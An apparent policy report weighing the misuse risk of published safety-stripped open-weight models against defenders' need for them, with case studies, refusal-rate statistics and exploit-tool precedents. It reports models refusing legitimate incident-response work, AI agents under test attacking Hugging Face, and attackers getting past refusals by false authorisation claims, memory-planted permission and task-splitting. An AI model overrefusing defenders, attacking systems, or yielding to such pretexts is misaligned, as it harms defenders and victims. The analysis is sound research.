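ThreatDown's 22 million downloads in a month are about half the total that all of Sokhansanj's models had accumulated by September 2025. Traffic has therefore probably increased a great deal, but 22 million downloads don't mean that 22 million people have a stripped model. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people download its models, and Sokhansanj points out that a rented server may download the same model again each time somebody starts it. A program that downloaded a model every hour would add 720 downloads in 30 days.

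Download counts can also understate use, because a company that hosts a stripped model can download it once and serve thousands of customers. This hardly mattered in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many hosts. It matters more now that companies such as Abliteration.ai sell access to stripped models.

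Sokhansanj reports that one unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as the 8,608 modified uploads combined.

Download counts also don't show why people want a model. Lin and colleagues sorted their models by the purposes the makers advertised, and some models had more than one. Erotic role-play appeared in 3,446 descriptions and offensive cybersecurity in 413, less than 4% of the total. Many people who download an uncensored model probably want it for sex or fiction, so total downloads are a poor measure of criminal use.

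The supply depends on a small number of people. The uploads Sokhansanj studied came from 1,303 accounts, but the 20 most popular accounts served 86% of the downloads, and one, mradermacher, served more than a fifth. Most of these accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams. A rule on publishing could therefore affect most downloads by reaching a few people, if they could be identified.

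### Applications and forum listings

Lin and colleagues also searched for applications that use uncensored models. They identified 52 websites, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also let users choose a censored or closed model. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the team found 229 applications, mostly harmless programs that people run at home. They considered 14 malicious, all of which produced erotic role-play or stories.

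One of the websites, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and ran on versions of Eric Hartford's Dolphin models. The site reportedly offered role-play prompts that involved child sexual abuse. It has rules against such prompts and had begun removing them, but some users disguised theirs. This case is unusual because researchers know which model was behind a documented misuse. The misuse did not involve breaking into computers.

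The team found less on criminal forums. Of 16,106 listings collected from three forums, 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of those advertised applications, including WormGPT. Its seller claimed that it ran on GPT-J, another EleutherAI base model, so it may have been built without stripping safety training from a model. In the other 12 listings, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute at home. A few such guides could help many people, but the listings don't show how many readers followed them.

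### What attackers typed

Attackers who use a hosted coding assistant often leave a log of their prompts on the machine where they ran it. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of logs it had collected from these machines. Most of the attackers in the study got past the models' refusals without clever tricks.

Attackers often said they owned the system or had permission to attack it. Others said the work was for a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people hack practice machines. One fraudster wrote a claim of permission into the assistant's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later conversation. Some attackers split a job into pieces that each looked innocent.

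Refusals hindered some users. One model replied that testing a company's systems without authorisation was illegal, and asked for a written agreement. Another built the basic parts of a tool for taking websites offline and objected only after the user had a working version, when the user seemed to be connecting nearly 2,000 Android televisions to it.

In one case, a Spanish speaker set up an AI agent to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. The model refused despite a lot of arguing, so the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The agent copied at least one app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal. Talos doesn't name the uncensored model, which could have been a stripped copy or one that never had refusals.

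Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection. This weakens the case for worrying about stripped models in particular, because a criminal who can get help by lying to a hosted model has less need for a stripped one. But the lie has to keep working throughout a long operation, in which an agent may take thousands of steps and a single refusal can stop it. The Telegram attacker's experience suggests that a stripped model can save a lot of time even when hosted models are easy to fool.

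The study can't show how often attackers choose hosted models over stripped models they run locally. Its logs came mainly from cloud-based tools, so it was bound to find mostly hosted models. Someone who runs a stripped model on a laptop through different software may leave no such log, and a careful attacker would delete any that existed.

Attackers' skill seems to have mattered more than their choice of model. Talos found that novices could produce working malicious tools but struggled to improve or repair them, while experienced attackers built very effective ones. If the same applies to stripped models, removing the refusals helps experts more than beginners. Experts could also do without a published stripped model more easily than beginners could.

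### BOSSAI

The best-documented attacks with stripped models used BOSSAI, a set of 12 AI agents that one man in Hualien, Taiwan, aimed at hundreds of organisations. The security company Acronis found the server he worked from, which held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations. Acronis' *BOSSAI* and The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) describe the attacks.

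He started with commercial models, which helped him build the system but refused every request to find or exploit a flaw. Several also responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-source models refused too, with lectures about the law. He then turned to abliterated models on his own hardware. The agents that carried out the attacks ran almost entirely on these, even though they were less effective and he was short of computing power.

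The agents got into, or collected data from, about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. The most serious confirmed theft was of emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, including incident times and street-level locations. The agents also reached the database of a company that makes fire-dispatch technology by logging in with a default password. At three Thai universities, they used SQL injection, an old technique in which the attacker gets a website to pass commands to its database.

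Much of the rest failed. One tool wrongly reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's disaster-response centre. The agents tried to guess logins for the national fire agency, with no confirmed success. They also skipped a Honduran military base because they had classed it as outside their assignment. The man had told them not to bother him, so he didn't correct them.

BOSSAI is good evidence that refusals can obstruct an attacker and that stripped models can let him continue. It also shows that a stripped model doesn't have to be very good to be useful. The attacker used better models for the tasks they would do and stripped models for the tasks they refused. In an experiment cited by Sokhansanj, researchers similarly got basic ransomware from an uncensored model and then used a more capable, restricted model to improve it.

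It is less clear whether the attacks depended on *published* stripped models. The attacker was able to assemble 12 attack agents, so he could probably have stripped a model himself. He might also have lied to commercial models to get past their refusals. Acronis doesn't know how those models would have reacted to a forged contract, but judging by the logs Talos studied, some would have accepted much less. Exploiting default passwords and SQL injection flaws doesn't require AI, so the models probably helped mainly by letting him try hundreds of targets alone.

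### Attackers who used other models

In another 2026 case, the attacker did not need a stripped model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran an agent on DeepSeek through the developer's own hosted service. In a session in May, the agent chose flaws to exploit, downloaded public attack code and looked for vulnerable servers. Its attacks failed because the targets required a login or lacked a particular setting. Working manually, the attacker stole data from three organisations.

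Unit 42 thinks this attacker chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. OpenAI's systems had refused requests and disabled an account that OpenAI linked to the campaign. Like the man in Taiwan, the attacker apparently ended up with a model that would comply with requests. The attacker used a stock model on DeepSeek's own servers, which a ban on stripped models would not cover.

The security company Hunt.io found that attackers in two separate sets of intrusions used commercial AI models to help carry out the operations. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes the second set, whose targets included the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party.

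Criminals who sell AI to other criminals also seem to prefer hosted models. ThreatDown examined storefronts such as Kriminal, Xanthorox and a service using the WormGPT name, and found that they relied on legitimate companies, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Kendra Krause, ThreatDown's general manager, said that these criminals rent their AI instead of building it. This fits poorly with the company's headline about 22 million downloads. According to ThreatDown, though, a criminal might still choose a free download because GhostGPT, a paid service, costs about $50 a week and sends every prompt through a provider that can record it or cut off access.

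In some cases nobody outside the investigation can tell what kind of model the attacker used. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* relays a claim by the Israeli company Dream that suspected Chinese hackers attacked Taiwan's government with open-source models. TechRadar notes that Dream's report doesn't identify the model or include confirmation from the victim. The report is also inconsistent about whether the attackers installed a way back in. "Open-source" could mean stock or stripped here, so the case can't be classified as misuse of either kind of model.

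### Servers left open

Over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys examined thousands of servers that anyone could reach over the internet and that ran open-weight models with Ollama, a popular program for running models. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, which carries a Reuters report, says that many of the models were variants of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and that someone had explicitly removed the guardrails in hundreds of instances.

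The researchers could read the system prompt in about a quarter of cases. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm, such as hacking, fraud or harassment. If the hidden prompts were similar, more than nine in ten of all the prompts would contain no obviously harmful instructions. But a stripped model can help a criminal without special instructions, so a harmless prompt is only weak evidence that the model isn't being misused.

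The survey identifies a risk that download counts don't capture. Strangers can use an open server without its owner's knowledge, so a red team that carelessly leaves its stripped model exposed could be supplying criminals. The researchers could see what was available to such people but usually not what they did with it. Their method would also miss properly configured servers.

### Official warnings in November

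Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) receives reports from organisations across the economy, so it has a broader view than any one company. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. When it launched the review on 3 November, the agency warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping to uncover flaws at a much higher rate, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

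Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers had combined software built for red teams with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers give people unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get.

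The two statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total stays the same if criminals start using AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand. The NCSC's remarks about cost and persistence suggest that the total may also rise, because an attacker who pays less for each attempt can make more of them.

The November warning is ambiguous about stripped models. An "open model" may be stock or stripped, and in tests, stock GLM-5.2 would often write exploits if nobody mentioned a crime. The agency's other explanation, resold access, involves hosted models. The warning is good evidence that attackers are using AI more, but it doesn't show how many of them needed a model without refusals.

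### What would have happened anyway

A crime adds to the marginal risk of publishing stripped models only if the criminal would have done less harm without them. The attacker in Unit 42's case and the services that ThreatDown studied relied on other people's hosted models. Stripped or otherwise uncensored models probably helped the man in Taiwan and the Telegram attacker, since both had already had requests refused. But both could set up AI agents, and people with that skill are the most likely to strip a model themselves, as the substitution argument implies. A published copy should make more difference to novices, but they rarely appear in the detailed cases involving stripped models.

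The record almost certainly omits a lot of misuse. Companies that host models can monitor how customers use them and publish what they find, but nobody can do this for a model running on someone's laptop. Researchers learned the details of BOSSAI from the attacker's own server. In the DeepSeek case, the attacker's AI agent revealed the operation by exposing its whole working folder to the internet. If an attacker avoids such mistakes, the victim sees ordinary-looking traffic, with little sign of whether a model produced it or which one.

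Crimes other than hacking are even harder to trace. NPR reports that one person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an unnamed "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. If a stripped model encouraged a lonely user towards violence, there might be no evidence of it unless the police examined the user's computer.

These accounts are also biased in ways that can make misuse look more serious than it is. Most come from companies that sell protection against attacks, which have a reason to publish the most alarming cases and little reason to write about a criminal who downloaded a stripped model, got poor results and gave up.

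The record is also a poor guide to larger models. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. Weak models and a lack of computing power held back BOSSAI's owner, but a customer of a hosted, stripped GLM-5.3 would have neither problem. Abliteration.ai began selling that service only at the end of August 2026, so there has been little time for anyone to discover misuse.

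### Data that would settle more

A better estimate would need figures for several steps. In a hypothetical example, investigators examine 1,000 break-ins, find that attackers used AI in 300, and identify a stripped model in 30. If 20 of those 30 attackers could easily have fooled a hosted model or stripped one themselves, the published copies made a difference in about ten cases. Those ten might still matter a great deal if one of them shut down a hospital. No public source supplies real figures for any of these steps.

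Hugging Face could supply part of the answer by publishing how many separate users download each stripped model, excluding automated traffic. When it removes a model, it could also measure whether downloads of similar models rise by about the same amount. If they do, the removal has only moved people elsewhere. If they don't, it has deterred some people, though the figures wouldn't show whether any of them were dangerous.

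Investigators could record which model an attacker used, where it came from, and what the attacker tried first. Acronis' account of BOSSAI comes close to this for one man. Police could do the same with computers seized for other reasons, producing a sample that doesn't depend on attackers exposing their own servers. For novices, an experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give each of three similar groups a search engine, a stock model or a stripped model, set them the same harmless practice task, and compare how far they got.

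Any of these studies would also have to identify the red teams, because download totals include both thieves and testers who download a stripped model for the hospital job.

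## Whether defenders need stripped models

A tester who downloads a stripped model may not need it, because a model with its refusals in place might have done the same job. The best-documented case of refusals hindering a defender is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in it suffered in July 2026.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the intruders, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, coordinated the attack on a shared message board. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions. Most of them achieved nothing, but the responders still had to work out which systems the agents had reached and which passwords and keys they had taken.

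Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used its own AI agents to analyze the log of the intrusion, which held more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

The team had started with hosted models, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' guardrails blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as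 launching one.

The team then moved the work to GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The intruders had hidden the stolen data by splitting it up, scrambling it with a key and compressing it, so a simple search of the logs missed most of the stolen secrets. Responders may not change a password if they don't know it was stolen. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the team used GLM-5.2 to work out the scheme and recover the key, and then found roughly four times as many secrets as the simple search had.

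Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a capable local model before they need one. It adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, gave similar advice in an article for SANS, a security training organisation: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A provider might well agree to lift its restrictions for a company under attack, but the approval might not come until after the attack has ended.

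### A stock model did the work

Many retellings blur the difference between an open-weight model and a stripped one. Ng (2026) wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face, was "not hobbled by excessive guardrails". That is fair, but a reader could easily conclude that the model never refused requests. It had refused most openly malicious requests in the US government's tests.

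noze identifies the version that Hugging Face used as NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*. NVIDIA labels it as quantised, which means that it stores each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. The label doesn't describe it as abliterated or uncensored. The responders therefore seem to have used a compressed stock model, whose refusals didn't get in the way of this work.

Moving to local hardware may have solved most of the problem by itself. A hosted Claude model has refusals trained into its weights, and Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. The Stack quotes Anthropic's explanation from 30 June that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier". Anthropic knew this would block some harmless work. A defender who runs a model locally, stock or stripped, has no such classifier. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't distinguish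 the model's own refusals from the classifier's blocks.

The disclosure also doesn't mention a programme for vetted users. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue now covers such investigations, so a company approved in advance might have been able to keep using a hosted model, if it was willing to send the evidence to an outside provider.

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, had a similar experience with less at stake. His *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) describes a security review of his team's open-source software. GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks and then stopped, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request. The team made progress with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, again using the stock versions.

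Some of these refusals depended on wording. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, relays security researcher Katie Moussouris's account of a test on code with known and planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but gave useful results when researchers asked it to fix the code.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

Studies of how often models refuse security work have produced rates from under 1% to 100%. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions of a refusal.

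*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from defenders in a US competition where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

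The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Claims of authorisation seemed to increase refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that included such a claim, but only 13.7% of the same prompts rewritten without it. They may have learned to associate these claims with attempts to trick them.

These refusal rates are probably overestimates. A program identified refusals by looking for set phrases, and it also counted vague or watered-down answers. In a sample of 200 responses, it flagged 50% as refusals, whereas human reviewers flagged 35%. One of its phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a good analysis of malware.

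Two other studies found almost no refusals, even for attacks. *PentestEval* (2025) recorded six refusals (0.93%) in 648 runs that asked models to write or revise exploits. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran 400 simulated penetration tests with four models, three of them hosted. The setup described the work as authorised and could repeat this once if a model refused at the start, and no model kept refusing after the reminder. So a claim of authorisation can also help, perhaps because in this study it came with a full description of a professional job. Neither study tested the hosted models that obstructed Hugging Face.

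Kassianik, Nelson and Singer tested Fable 5 in July for *Beyond Success Rate* (2026). They gave models 39 practice hacking challenges and 31 questions about the logs of two staged break-ins, running each challenge and question three times. Fable 5 refused all 117 hacking runs but only five of the 93 runs on the log questions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 hacking runs and none of the log questions. The older GPT-5.5 refused seven hacking runs and solved 94.1% of the challenges, more than any other model in the study.

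| Model | Hacking challenges solved | Investigation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before verification | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after verification | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.5% | 68.2% |

"Verification" here means the researchers' account had passed the first tier of OpenAI's identity checks, which is below the tier that unlocks the permissive variants. After verification, the share of challenges GPT-5.6 Sol solved rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. The researchers warn that other things may have changed between the two sets of runs, and the drop in the investigation score suggests something did, but so large a rise is hard to explain without the verification. OpenAI's August test found that Blue access barely changed the same model's answers to advanced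 attack requests, so the benefit may be limited to milder work such as practice challenges.

The study has two other weaknesses. The first refusal could end a run, but a person would probably reword the request and try again. The investigation questions are old and public, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any logs, so the high scores partly reflect memory.

Hosted models' refusals also change from one release to the next. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported in November that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as the previous model's. Developers may be able to reduce refusals further. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how much a request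 would contribute to an attack against how much it would help defenders and how often honest users make it. If hosted models get better at this, defenders will have less reason to use stripped models.

### Four tools for four jobs

A defender can choose between a hosted public model, a vetted permissive variant, a stock open-weight model and a stripped one.

| Tool | Refusals | Ability | Confidentiality | Access in an emergency |
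|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted public model | From almost none to nearly all, depending on the model and the job | Among the best when it answers | Evidence goes to the provider | Immediate, unless a guardrail blocks the work |
| Permissive variant | Few within its field | Probably the best for exploits | Evidence goes to the provider, which may keep it | Immediate with prior approval, otherwise slow |
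| Stock open-weight model | Few in most security work, more for openly harmful text | Usually some months behind the best closed models | Evidence can stay in house | Immediate if the team has installed and tested it |
| Stripped model | Fewest | About the same as the stock version, or somewhat worse | Evidence can stay in house, but not with a hosted service | As for the stock version, plus time to make or check the copy |

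For log forensics, a hosted public model may be good enough if the logs contain no secrets and little live attack code. Refusals were rare in Kassianik and colleagues' investigations. When the logs are full of malicious code and working passwords, as Hugging Face's were, a local stock model is the safer choice. GLM-5.2 scored 68.2% to Claude Opus 4.8's 93.9%, but a higher-scoring model is no help if it refuses to process the logs. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported better results for GLM-5.2, which the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

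A small team is likely to have more trouble with hardware than with refusals. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts GLM-5.2 at about 753 billion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up roughly 377 gigabytes, and running the model requires additional memory. Stripping the model's safeguards wouldn't make it smaller, and a hospital can't expect to buy and set up suitable machines during a network intrusion.

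Malware analysis is similar, though refusals are more likely because the analyst has to show the model the malicious code. A security firm with Daybreak Blue could use a hosted model that refuses less often for samples it is free to share. If a sample contains a client's data, the firm may have to keep it in house. GLM-5.2 decoded most of the intruders' hidden code at Hugging Face, so a stock model can do at least some of this work. A stripped model would be useful if the stock one refused to analyze a sample, but none of these studies shows how often that happens.

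For exploit validation, which is the hospital tester's job, an approved firm would probably do best with a permissive variant such as GPT-6 Cyber. An independent tester usually can't get one, but could use a stock open-weight model, where refusals are a small problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none of its 117 hacking runs, and GLM-5.2 never refused the US government's exploit-building tasks when the prompt didn't mention a crime. A stripped copy would therefore rarely save the tester more than the effort of rewording a refused prompt.

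The bank that needs hostile prompts to test its chatbot has the strongest case for using a stripped model. The prompts must sound like a fraudster or someone planning violence, so the bank can't leave the harmful purpose out of its request. Stock models are much less likely to comply when that purpose is stated, as Sokhansanj's tests of unsafe prompts showed. Asking for fraud instructions isn't quite the same as asking for prompts that a fraudster might type, but a model may well refuse both.

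Open-weight models can also refuse often. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a range of models the same biology research prompts, and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9% of them. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be plainly legitimate. A bank could try several stock models and use whichever refused least, but a team testing a chatbot's answers on biological weapons might find that none would write the worst prompts. Approved access to a developer's helpful-only model would meet the same need as a stripped model, if developers offered it for this work. The bank also has less reason than the hospital to insist on a local copy, because its prompts contain fewer secrets than the hospital's logs.

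### A comparison on matched tasks

A fair test of how much stripping adds would compare two copies of the same open-weight model, one stock and one stripped. Neither Campbell and colleagues nor Kassianik and colleagues tested a stripped model, so their results can't show this. Comparing a stripped model with Fable 5 wouldn't isolate the effect of stripping, because the two also differ in ability and hosting.

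What matters to a defender is the share of tasks the model finishes:

share finished = (1 − share refused) × success rate on the tasks it attempts

Stripping a model helps only if removing its refusals adds more successes than the damage to its abilities takes away. Suppose a stock model refuses 1% of exploit tasks, close to the rate in *PentestEval*, and succeeds at 70% of the rest, so it completes 69.3% overall. A stripped copy that refuses nothing but succeeds at only 68% is slightly worse. Now suppose the stock model refuses 60% of requests for hostile prompts, and 90% of those it writes are usable, so it fulfills 36% of requests. A stripped copy that refuses nothing would fulfill 50% even if only half of its prompts were usable.

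Apart from the 1%, those figures are invented. To measure them, researchers could take a capable model such as GLM-5.3 and prepare several private tasks for each of the four jobs. They would run the stock model twice, once with no explanation and once with a system prompt describing the contract and its limits. They would also run copies stripped by abliteration and by further training, along with a hosted public model and a permissive variant. Every model would get the same tools, time and budget, and a tester could reword a refused request, as people do at work. Experts would grade the results without knowing which model had produced them.

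The graders should count finished work, mistakes and any action outside the contract. For the bank, they would count how many different prompts got the chatbot to break its rules, since many versions of one weak prompt are no use. The researchers should also record how long each job took, including time spent rewording.

The most informative comparison would be between the stripped copies and the stock model that had been told about the contract. If they completed the same number of log, malware and exploit tasks, defenders would have little reason to keep a stripped model for those jobs. If the stripped copies did much better on hostile prompts, that would justify keeping one to test AI systems, unless an approved hosted model could do about as well. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a model small enough for an ordinary workstation, because many small teams can't run GLM-5.3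 and a smaller model may refuse different things.

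## What happened when attack tools were published or licensed

For now, the closest precedent for sharing stripped models is exploit frameworks, which both red teams and criminals have used for more than twenty years. HD Moore published Metasploit in 2003 for anyone to use. Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, was sold only to buyers its makers had screened, but criminals got hold of it too.

### A free tool and a screened one

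Metasploit is a library of attack code with a common set of controls. The hospital's tester can look up a known flaw in the appointments server, choose the matching exploit and quickly find out whether it works. Rapid7, the security company that owns Metasploit, gives away the core program under an open-source licence without checking who downloads it, and sells a version with more automation and support.

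Cobalt Strike is used mainly after a break-in. It puts a small program called a Beacon on a compromised machine, and the Beacon receives commands from a server that the attacker runs. A red team can use it to show how far an intruder could get through a hospital's network and whether the staff would notice.

Strategic Cyber LLC, the original developer, wrote that it worked hard to limit Cobalt Strike to security professionals doing ethical testing. Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, says it compares every order and trial request with US government lists of prohibited parties, and considers whether the applicant's location and intended use are plausible. Only approved applicants can download the software. They must agree to use it ethically and to follow US export controls, and some also certify a detailed statement of permitted uses.

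Criminals avoided these checks by cracking stolen older versions. Britain's National Crime Agency reports that pirated copies became the "go-to" intrusion tool from the mid-2010s. The legal product comes with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use it. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations. Microsoft says that in one of these, on Ireland's public health service in 2021, the intruders hijacked more than 80% of the IT system before demanding a ransom.

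The security company Recorded Future has counted the control servers that run each tool. In 2020 it found 1,441 for Cobalt Strike and 1,122 for Metasploit, according to a TechRadar article, *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. The company's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) puts Cobalt Strike at more than half of all the servers it linked to offensive tools, and Metasploit at just over 10%. Some of those servers belonged to honest testers, but screening didn't make Cobalt Strike rarer among attackers than Metasploit, which is free. Screening may still have limited the tool's spread, since nobody knows how common it would have become otherwise. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's popularity partly to ease of use and partly to source code that leaked years ago.

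Screening failed to contain Cobalt Strike partly because the software runs on the customer's own computers. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* explains that, apart from updates, the program doesn't "phone home". Fortra can refuse a sale, but it can't watch what a buyer does or switch off a stolen copy. Each licence has a customer ID number that could help an investigator trace a leaked copy to its buyer, though someone able to crack the software can probably change the number too.

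Other sellers have tried to learn from this. MDSec, which makes a rival tool called Nighthawk, sets a high price and a minimum number of licences so that mostly established red teams apply. It doesn't let prospective buyers run trial copies on their own machines, because it considers such trials one of the most likely ways for a product to leak. People criticised the company on social media for the price and the minimum order, which would exclude even honest independent testers. Strict sales policies also don't always work. Brute Ratel C4, another closed commercial tool, leaked and circulated on criminal forums.

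### The action against cracked copies

In 2022 Google released 165 rules for detecting Cobalt Strike's components. Greg Sinclair, a Google security engineer, said in Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* that the aim was "to move the tool back to the domain of legitimate red teams". According to SecurityWeek, cracked copies are usually at least one version behind, so Google wrote rules for old versions only. Paying customers with the latest version could therefore keep testing without triggering the rules.

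On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among health organisations, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies. They had argued partly on copyright grounds, because criminals had altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code. The partners later seized more than 200 web domains, which a Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive were generally under US jurisdiction. Fortra said unauthorised servers now stayed up for less than a week after detection in the United States, and less than two weeks worldwide.

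Police in several countries followed in June 2024 with a week of action led by the National Crime Agency. They targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. The operation had taken two and a half years to prepare. Trellix, a security company that supplied data to the police, reports in *Cracking Cobalt Strike* that it found 12,314 Cobalt Strike servers over two years of that work. Attackers can rent a new server in minutes, so a week of takedowns could remove only a small part of the supply.

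Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra has an interest in that result, but Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, has also recorded large falls, including a 41% drop in misuse in the first half of 2024 (*Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024*). Cobalt Strike still remained the most common malicious program in Spamhaus' counts throughout 2025, until Sliver, a free, open-source framework, overtook it in 2026. The figures below come from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul - Dec 2025* and *Botnet Threat Update Jan - Jun 2026*.

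| Framework | Distribution | Control servers, Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | Sold to screened buyers | 4,107 | 3,451 | 1,110 |
| Sliver | Free, open source | 1,177 | 1,904 | 3,008 |
| Havoc | Free, open source | 458 | 515 | 357 |
| All three | | 5,742 | 5,870 | 4,475 |

Between the last two periods, the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 2,341 and the number of Sliver servers rose by 1,104. If every new Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike server, Sliver, which is free, made up for nearly half of the decline. The total for the three frameworks fell by 24%, but malicious control servers of every kind fell by 30%, so the crackdown may not have reduced attackers' use of frameworks. Spamhaus doesn't know whether disruption or a change of tactics explains Cobalt Strike's decline.

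Trellix criticized the screening of Cobalt Strike buyers because the tool's previous owners had restricted purchases by cybersecurity vendors. Many vendors believe this left them less able to protect their customers from a tool that criminals already had.

### Rules for publishing a flaw

The security community has had more time to work out how to publish flaws than how to publish tools. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to write a patch before anyone publishes the details, but a vendor may do nothing for a year while criminals find the same flaw.

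Researchers usually give a vendor a fixed deadline to patch a flaw before they publish it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, allows 90 days. If the vendor produces a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. It allows only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long used 45 days. A deadline puts pressure on the vendor because publication will embarrass it and endanger its customers, and the vendor can prevent most of that harm by writing the patch.

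Publishing a working exploit along with the details of a flaw may persuade a reluctant manager to approve the repair, but it also saves attackers the work of writing one. Many researchers therefore describe the flaw first and hold back the exploit until users have had time to patch.

### What early exploits did to attacks and patching

Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. The median delay between a flaw becoming public and its exploit code appearing was only two days, so a longer delay would require a real change in behaviour from people who publish exploits.

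The most useful test of publishing exploits early is *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 study by the Cyentia Institute with the security company Kenna. People who release an exploit before the patch argue that it makes organisations patch faster and helps defenders spot attacks sooner. The study checked this by combining records of more than 6 billion vulnerabilities, on 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, with data on real attacks from Fortinet and other sources, for flaws published from 2017 to 2020.

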